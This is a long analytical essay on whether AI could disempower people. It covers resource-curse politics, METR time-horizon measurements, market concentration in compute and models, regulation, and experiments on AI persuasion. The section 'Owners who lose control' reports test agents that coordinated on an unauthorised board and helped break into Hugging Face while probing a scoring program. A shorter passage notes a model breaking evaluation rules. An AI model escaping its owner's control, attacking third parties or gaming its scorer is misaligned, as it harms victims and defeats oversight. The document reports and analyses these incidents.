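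Oil offers a closer parallel to AI, because it gives a government revenue that takes few workers to produce. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that such governments could tax lightly, buy support and pay for more internal security. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states might differ from others for reasons that predated the oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals.

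A third study partly reconciles the two. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies had taken much of the profit. In the 1970s many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. If that explanation is right, the effect depends on who receives the revenue, and a government that has to collect taxes from powerful AI companies is in a different position from one that owns an oilfield.

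The oil states also show that people can lose bargaining power without becoming poor. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait pay no income tax and receive generous public services, but they have much less say in government than Norwegians, whose democracy was well established before the country found oil. Qataris and Kuwaitis have kept a good deal of personal choice without much political agency. Migrant workers do most of the manual labour in the Gulf, and the economy depends on them far more than on citizens, but they have less of both kinds of freedom because their employers can replace them and the state can deport them.

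Britain's early factories suggest that being needed does not always make people powerful. Industry needed workers more than ever, yet in *Engels' Pause* (2009) the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that real wages rose by only 12% between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 46%. For part of that time, the law banned workers from combining to demand higher pay. In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers gained a larger share only later, after they had won the right to organise and to vote and when newer industries such as the railways created jobs for them. The reforms that eventually came were large. The share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from about 40% in 1870 to 100% by 1900, and before the First World War the government also introduced pensions and insurance against sickness and unemployment.

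The political changes and the new jobs came within a few decades of each other, so it is difficult to say how much each raised wages. As Carvalho summarises the book, new technology raises wages only if workers have some power and the technology makes them more productive instead of replacing them. AI could replace workers even where they have votes and unions. In 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson expected AI to lower many people's wages but not to eliminate work, because they thought its abilities were limited. Carvalho's scenario assumes that AI goes much further.

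The history supports a weaker version of premise 4 than its proponents usually state. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can act together to withhold what they provide. Workers have often struggled to do this, and they would lose that leverage if the economy stopped needing them.

### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard reply to the claim that machines will make people useless is that even someone who is worse than a machine at everything should still do the tasks at which their disadvantage is smallest, because this frees the machine for other work. Suppose an hour of computing time can produce either 100 contracts or 10 lesson plans, while a person can write one of either in an hour. The machine could write 10 contracts in the time it takes to write a lesson plan, while the person could write only one. As long as computing time is scarce, the person should write lesson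 plans. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the blogger Noah Smith (2024) argues similarly that a shortage of computing power could keep people employed on good wages.

By this reasoning, some work will remain worth doing, but the pay may be too low to live on. If an hour of computing costs $50 and a machine-made lesson plan costs $5, a person who takes an hour to write one can earn at most $5. If computing falls to $5 an hour, that person can earn at most 50 cents. Horses probably kept a comparative advantage over tractors at some tasks, but those tasks didn't earn enough to cover their feed. Some customers will pay more for a human teacher or priest, but they need incomes of their own. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, which would make necessities more expensive as wages fell.

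Wages could also be a poor early warning. In a scenario that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from other economists, wages rise at first, while people do the shrinking number of tasks that machines can't. They then collapse shortly before automation is complete. That may be right, but proponents can then read both rising and falling wages as signs that their prediction is coming true.

Even a decent wage might not preserve people's bargaining power. If AI tripled the size of the economy and people's demands tripled too, concessions would cost the ruler in the earlier example 60, while repression would cost only 40 because labour revenue would still be 60. The comparative advantage argument makes mass destitution less likely, but people could be well paid and still contribute too small a share of the economy for a ruler to worry about them.

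### Slow diffusion

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most forecasts have all of this happening far too quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people and organisations to adopt it, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and working practices around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to move into jobs directing and supervising AI systems. If they are right, labour revenue would fall slowly or not at all, and voters, courts and unions would have time to respond.

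Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only when they no longer have a realistic way to overrule the system, replace it or change the institutions that rely on it. Proponents of the "biological gadgets" argument should therefore be able to say which step people couldn't reverse, but they rarely do.

Slow change is still consistent with this mechanism. The ruler in the example starts to prefer repression when labour revenue falls below 20, whether that takes five years or fifty. Gradual disempowerment has always been a theory about slow change, and a slow decline may be harder to resist because no single event prompts people to strike. Governments also have reasons to speed up the change. Carvalho lists competition with China and the need for economic growth to pay for pensions and healthcare, which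 ageing populations make steadily more expensive.

Slow change does give people time to act while they still have bargaining power. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that they should use it to secure things that are hard to take back, such as ownership, legal rights and a share in control, rather than promises of future generosity, which the elite can withdraw once it stops needing them. People probably won't do this before the need becomes obvious, since most reforms in Acemoglu and Robinson's account followed a crisis.

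### What a central planner cannot know

Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as rival ways of processing data. In his account, the Soviet Union made worse decisions than the United States partly because no central office could process enough information in time. AI might reverse this, since machine learning improves with more data. A government that forced a billion people to hand over their DNA and medical records could train better medical algorithms than one that respected privacy.

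The economist Friedrich Hayek had answered a version of this claim in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that the information an economy needs is scattered among people who know their own circumstances, such as a shipper who knows of a half-empty vessel, and that they reveal it through what they buy, sell and charge. A faster computer solves the calculation problem but doesn't get people to reveal what they know.

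Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace apply a similar idea to dictators in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). People who fear punishment hide bad news, so the data an authoritarian government collects reflect its own policies and prejudices. An AI system trained on those data will tend to confirm them, and the ruler will trust the result because it comes from a machine. The three writers argue that democracies have their own problems with AI, but that elections, courts and a free press still expose unwelcome facts.

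This is a good argument against Harari's claim that AI favours central control. It is less reassuring about bargaining power, because a government can make terrible decisions and stay in office. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary held back industrialisation in the nineteenth century for fear that it would weaken their grip on power. Both empires did collapse under the strain of a war against industrial rivals, but only after a long time. Some data, such as a phone's location, are also hard to fake. The argument is weakest when applied to companies, because they learn a good deal whenever customers buy something or stop buying it.

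### Owners who lose control

Events have since cast doubt on Harari's assumption that AI will obey its owners. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, in a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated what happened next and reported on it in August. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

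The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI owns some of the world's strongest AI systems, yet according to its technical report, also published in August, it did not find out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

The incident is limited evidence because the agents were being tested on breaking into computers, OpenAI contained them once it knew, and nothing they did suggested a goal of governing anyone. Still, the systems clearly acted outside their owner's control, which counts against the strong form of premise 2, in which the elite decides how to use the most powerful AI.

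Ordinary people gain little when an owner loses control of a system, because that control doesn't pass to the public. But the incident does give rulers a practical reason to keep relying on humans, since a police force that might attack the wrong target is a liability. In the earlier example, suppose that AI cuts the direct cost of repression from 10 to 4 but the risk of such accidents adds 8. The total is then 12 and the threshold falls to 16, so people would keep their bargaining power for longer than they would without AI. That protection would last only until developers made the systems reliable, which they are trying hard to do for good reasons of their own.

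## How large the gap is, and who controls data, chips and models

An employer or a ruler can do without people only if AI can do their work. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how close AI has come to doing so.

### What a time horizon measures

METR pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR uses the results to estimate how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent would succeed half the time. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

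A simplified version of the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls. Suppose that *h* is four hours and *b* is 1. The agent would then complete 67% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. To succeed 80% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of an hour or less. An employer who needs reliable work therefore gets much less from an agent than its 50% horizon suggests.

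An average also obscures how much a model's success varies between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, then corrected the estimate to about 12 hours in March. In May it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16. The Opus figure is therefore the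 last high estimate of much use, and even that one is very uncertain.

According to METR (2026), the June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how evaluators scored runs in which the model broke the rules. A November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. This figure is second-hand and has no uncertainty interval, and most of the human times behind it are estimates.

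METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculations allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Some doublings may also be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

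None of these numbers measures the capability gap exactly. METR compares agents with professionals who have about five years' experience on average, and a model with a one-week horizon still fails half of the week-long tasks. Most people, however, couldn't do any of those tasks. Which comparison matters depends on the version of the argument. The irrelevance version needs AI to match the experts, because an employer deciding whether to replace programmers will compare AI with programmers. But for someone trying to work out what a bank's software did with their application, the gap is already very wide.

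### Work that is harder to check

METR designed its original tasks so that a computer could check the answers. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, which is much harder to do for managing a ward or choosing what to research. The research institute Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

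METR's November update included some of this harder work. Models had to design new tests of AI, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI ability.

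When OpenAI's researchers give its agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete 46% of them, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, they complete 35%, up from 13%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI published these figures, and the Russian technology site iXBT reported them in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise could understate or overstate progress.

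The investor and writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the benchmark charts. He calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times testers who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well might finish up to ten times faster. Even if that explains a full factor of ten, the tasks AI can handle at these companies would still be three or four times shorter than the charts imply. That is a large error in a forecast for next year, but task lengths on the charts double every few months, so it amounts to a delay of less than a year if AI improves at the same rate on real work. Naam argues that it improves much more slowly there, but his evidence for this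 covers only a few months at one company.

Premise 1 therefore holds for well-defined work on computers and is unproven for most other work. But testing how well AI does tasks doesn't measure its power over people. An agent that can write a week's worth of software has no authority over anyone until an employer, a bank or a state gives it some, and other people have to rely on the result. The software that turned down the nurse's car loan could be a simple scoring formula that would fail every one of METR's tasks, but it has power over her because the lender acts on its output.

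AI use has also grown more slowly than AI ability. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows more than fourfold in eight months. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow diffusion, though a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank with millions of borrowers.

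### Who holds how much

Premise 2 covers several things a company could own. The table gives the best available share figure for each, with its date, because some of the figures are old.

| Layer | What the figure covers | Largest holders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | General web searches in the United States | Google, nearly 90% | 2020 |
| Chips | AI computing power worldwide | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | End of 2025 |
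| Data centres | Performance of known AI supercomputers | Companies, about 80%; sites in the United States, about 75% | March 2025 |
| Models | Business spending on language models | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | Late 2025 |
| Users | Visits to chatbot websites | ChatGPT about 65%, Google's Gemini about 22% | January 2026 |

Nobody has a figure for each company's share of the world's personal data, and it isn't clear what such a figure would mean, since a tax file and a holiday photograph have no common unit. Search queries are a reasonable substitute because a court has examined them. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries each day as all its rivals combined. Google uses those queries to improve its results, which attracts more queries.

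Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems, is easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that the five big owners' share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google alone holds about a quarter of the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed. The others depend mainly on Nvidia. Nvidia also depends on them, because four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. Epoch's records miss some owners, so the shares are approximate.

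The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI points out that Google divides its compute between its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent it. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly rented theirs. Epoch AI also found that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, though their share could grow a great deal within a few years. For now, hospitals and universities can still rent compute that the laboratories haven't taken.

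*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 machines built since 2019. Companies owned 40% of the total performance in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities shrank. About 75% of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and secretive owners are probably missing from it. Still, the shift to company ownership is large, and public researchers increasingly need a company's permission, or have to pay its prices, to study the largest systems.

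The model figures come from a survey of American businesses by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The chatbot figures come from Similarweb, which estimates website traffic and so misses much of what people do in apps.

### One number for concentration

Economists often sum up a market with the Herfindahl index. They square each firm's percentage share and add the results. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

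40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 in this example. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The index squares each firm's share, so large firms count for more. Google's share of search alone contributes about 8,000, the two leading chatbots contribute about 4,600, and the three leading sellers of models about 2,800. The published shares for compute allow only a range. If Google has 25% and the other four companies split their combined 46% equally, the index is about 1,150. If one of the four has as much as Google and another has nearly all the rest, it is about 1,700. Smaller owners would add a little.

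Ownership of compute is the least concentrated of the four, though writers who fear concentration tend to worry about it most. But the index describes a single moment, so it doesn't distinguish a market whose leader changes every few months from one whose leader never changes. It also doesn't account for ownership ties between firms. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which competes with Google's models, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI.

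### Leaders come and go

No model clearly surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a year after its release in March 2023. Leads now tend to be shorter. Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits fell from about 87% to 65% in the year to January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and says it beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

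Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a more direct challenge to premise 2, because their makers can't take them back. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, with an average gap of eight points on Epoch's index. These figures are not quite consistent, since the leading score has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months. If the lag is four months and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best open model can handle tasks a little less than half as long as the best closed one. That would be enough for a newspaper or a union to run a capable system that no company could switch off.

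Prices are falling as well. OpenAI charges 20% less per unit of text for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, and says the new model costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2 on the same test. That comparison is a seller's claim about its rival, but customers can check the prices. Heavy use is still expensive. At the prices outsiders pay, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up 62% in a month, and the top tenth used about $23,000. People outside the companies could buy the same tools, but few could afford to use them that much.

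The usual reply to this evidence is that although models compete, the same companies still own the computers that run them. In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the largest technology companies gain whichever model wins, because start-ups rent their computers and reach customers through their platforms. Open models need chips too, and someone who downloads one may run it in Amazon's data centre. The cost of this infrastructure keeps newcomers out. The largest owners spent $156.1 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch projects more than $1 trillion for 2027.

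The Herfindahl figures make this reply look weaker than it is. Compute is less concentrated than models at any given moment, but OpenAI lost almost half of its share of business customers in two years, while the five big owners of compute increased their share of compute. Premise 2 requires lasting control, and the evidence for that is much better for chips and data centres than for models. However, that control is split among at least five rivals, who would have to cooperate to deny compute to everybody else.

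### What the companies keep for themselves

Comparisons between open and closed models cover only what companies have released. An 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, published in November, found three models better than any the public has seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The models finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, and the company's staff already use them.

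METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's own AI. If this is right, a four-month lag leaves followers further behind each year, because the leaders make more progress in four months. It also means a company can benefit from a model for months before outsiders know what it can do.

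The evidence is hard to assess. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, saying publication could help competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

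Companies also release models with some abilities switched off. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same level, and OpenAI released it with what it calls its strongest safeguards so far. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released outside the company with a "High" rating for helping to improve AI.

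Withholding a model can be a sensible safety measure. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, a criminal could use it to attack a hospital, so giving it first to people who can repair the flaws helps protect the public. But a company seeking a private advantage would do much the same thing and could give the same reason. One way to tell the two motives apart is to ask whether the company also refrains from using the dangerous ability until it has safeguards, or uses the model to get further ahead while denying it to the public. Much of the public evidence about this comes from the companies themselves.

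### Judges, regulators and auditors

Premise 5, that no check reverses the process, is easiest to test on Google. The US government sued the company over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, Chrome browser or Gemini chatbot, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified rivals. He refused to make it sell Chrome and let it keep paying phone makers for prominent placement, though he later limited default contracts to a year. Google appealed in January 2026.

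The data-sharing order may be more than critics of premise 5 hoped for, because it targets the cycle in which queries improve search results and better results attract more queries. But it came almost five years after the lawsuit began. Mehta wrote that generative AI had changed the course of the case, since chatbots had started to compete with search. That competition helped persuade him to go easier on Google, which also owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

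The European Union can act without first proving a monopoly. Its AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to document them, and the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. Having to withdraw a model from a market of 450 million people is probably the stronger threat. But the Act deals with whether a model is safe and lawful, so a company could meet every requirement while its market share grew.

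The White House accord of 29 September 2026 requires less. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a board committee, and to appoint an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but it may make concealing a problem more embarrassing for a company, and auditors' findings could give Congress a reason to legislate. Like the EU's rules for models, it does not address who owns the chips.

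Outside evaluators have gained some access to AI companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Thezvi's *AI #197* reports that by early December OpenAI had also agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set out what he thinks AI legislation should contain. When Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, he reportedly answered mostly that he did not know or did not recall. Mother Jones compares evaluators unfavourably with bank examiners, whom banks can't turn away, because METR's access to Anthropic depends on the company's policy.

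## Whether AI and its operators can steer what people think

Controlling the strongest models gives a company or government influence over public opinion only if those models can change people's minds. Researchers have tested this in conversations, where a chatbot argues for a position, and on social media feeds, where software decides which posts people see. The best studies randomly assign people to a treatment or comparison group, so later differences between the groups should come from the treatment.

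### Arguing with a chatbot

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

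On average across its versions, the treatment moved people 9.4 points towards the statement. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Developers' changes after that initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team then trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this second model rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-weight models and made a small one as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore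 build a persuasive chatbot, which counts against the idea that only the owners of the largest computers can steer people. But the group would need a record of which replies work, and companies with popular chatbots can collect one much more easily.

Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

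Accuracy fell, however, when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts to persuade. Under those instructions, 62% of its claims were more accurate than not, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the conversations, the figure was 81%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate.

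The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. The false claims probably appear because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of good ones. A person who changes their mind after hearing sound evidence hasn't lost any agency, but one who does so after hearing half a dozen falsehoods is choosing among options that somebody has misdescribed.

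### Champions and canvassers

A skilled human might have shifted those people's views just as far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first released in June 2026. In the first three, human persuaders and AI models argued for positions on ten British policy questions, in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

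| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers chosen at random | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
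| AI models | An instruction to argue with facts | About 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They wrote more and made more claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness could have been due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An argument in person might therefore go differently, because no one can speak that fast. Volume also makes errors harder to catch. Whether listeners thought their partner had lied to them was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

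In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI model, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. So AI can change behaviour as well as survey answers, though giving away part of a small, unexpected bonus is easy to agree to.

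When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 answered the policy questions, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

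Hackenburg and colleagues worked with paid volunteers who agreed to discuss politics with a stranger, without knowing whether the stranger was a machine. Outside a study, most people would probably stop chatting long before 14 minutes were up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work and has an interest in finding risks, but it registered its plans for the main experiments in advance and published the data.

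### What personal data adds

Personalizing arguments made them only slightly more persuasive in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, though many people fear that a company could use what it knows about them to find an argument they can't resist. The researchers gave models a participant's existing opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender, party and other details. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method of using the data added more than one point.

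Other studies disagree about whether tailoring helps. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that messages GPT-4 tailored to personal attributes were no more persuasive on average than a well-written generic one. Another team found that messages ChatGPT adapted to people's personalities were usually more persuasive than generic ones, though the advantage depended on the trait and the subject. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as still split and cites an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it knew its opponents' demographic details.

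Some of the disagreement may come from how good the generic message is. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that tailored messages rarely do better than the single message that works best across the whole population. If one argument about hospital funding persuades nearly everybody, a campaign gains little by writing fifty others. Tailoring can help more when the same argument attracts some people and repels others.

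These experiments used a few facts about each participant, usually supplied by the participants themselves. A company with ten years of someone's searches, purchases and messages might do better, but outsiders can't test that. Besides tailoring the wording of messages, a campaign could use such data to work out which voters are undecided and when they are likely to be reading, so it doesn't waste messages on everyone else.

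### Rearranging the feed

If most people encounter AI steering at all, it is through the order of the posts in their social media feeds. Academics and Meta ran the largest early tests together on Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, around the 2020 US election. The academics published the first results in 2023.

For about three months, one experiment gave a random share of more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. According to George Washington University's summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), these people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023)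 cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for some of 23,377 users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Removing reshared posts or political advertisements also changed attitudes little, if at all.

For a few years these results were the best evidence that feeds do not steer people. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its feed during the election, so the comparison groups may have seen a milder version than usual. Three experiments on X, formerly Twitter, conducted without the platform's cooperation, have since found effects.

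Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues studied 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint that *Science* published in 2025 under another title). A browser extension used a language model to find posts in their feeds that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while the comparison groups kept their normal feeds. The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 points colder. The researchers did not measure how long the change lasted. About three-quarters of participants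 said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative feeds on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved constructive posts up, and one added news from reliable outlets. The gap between users' feelings for their own party and for the other party was 1.5 degrees smaller among those given the new feeds than among those who kept the platforms' own ranking. In the United States that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction was equal to about two and a half years of growth. But it was barely large enough to rule out chance, and the researchers found no effect on support for political violence or knowledge of the news. They could alter feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones,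 so the full effect might be larger.

Both teams designed their own rankings. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X used in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users either to X's algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks.

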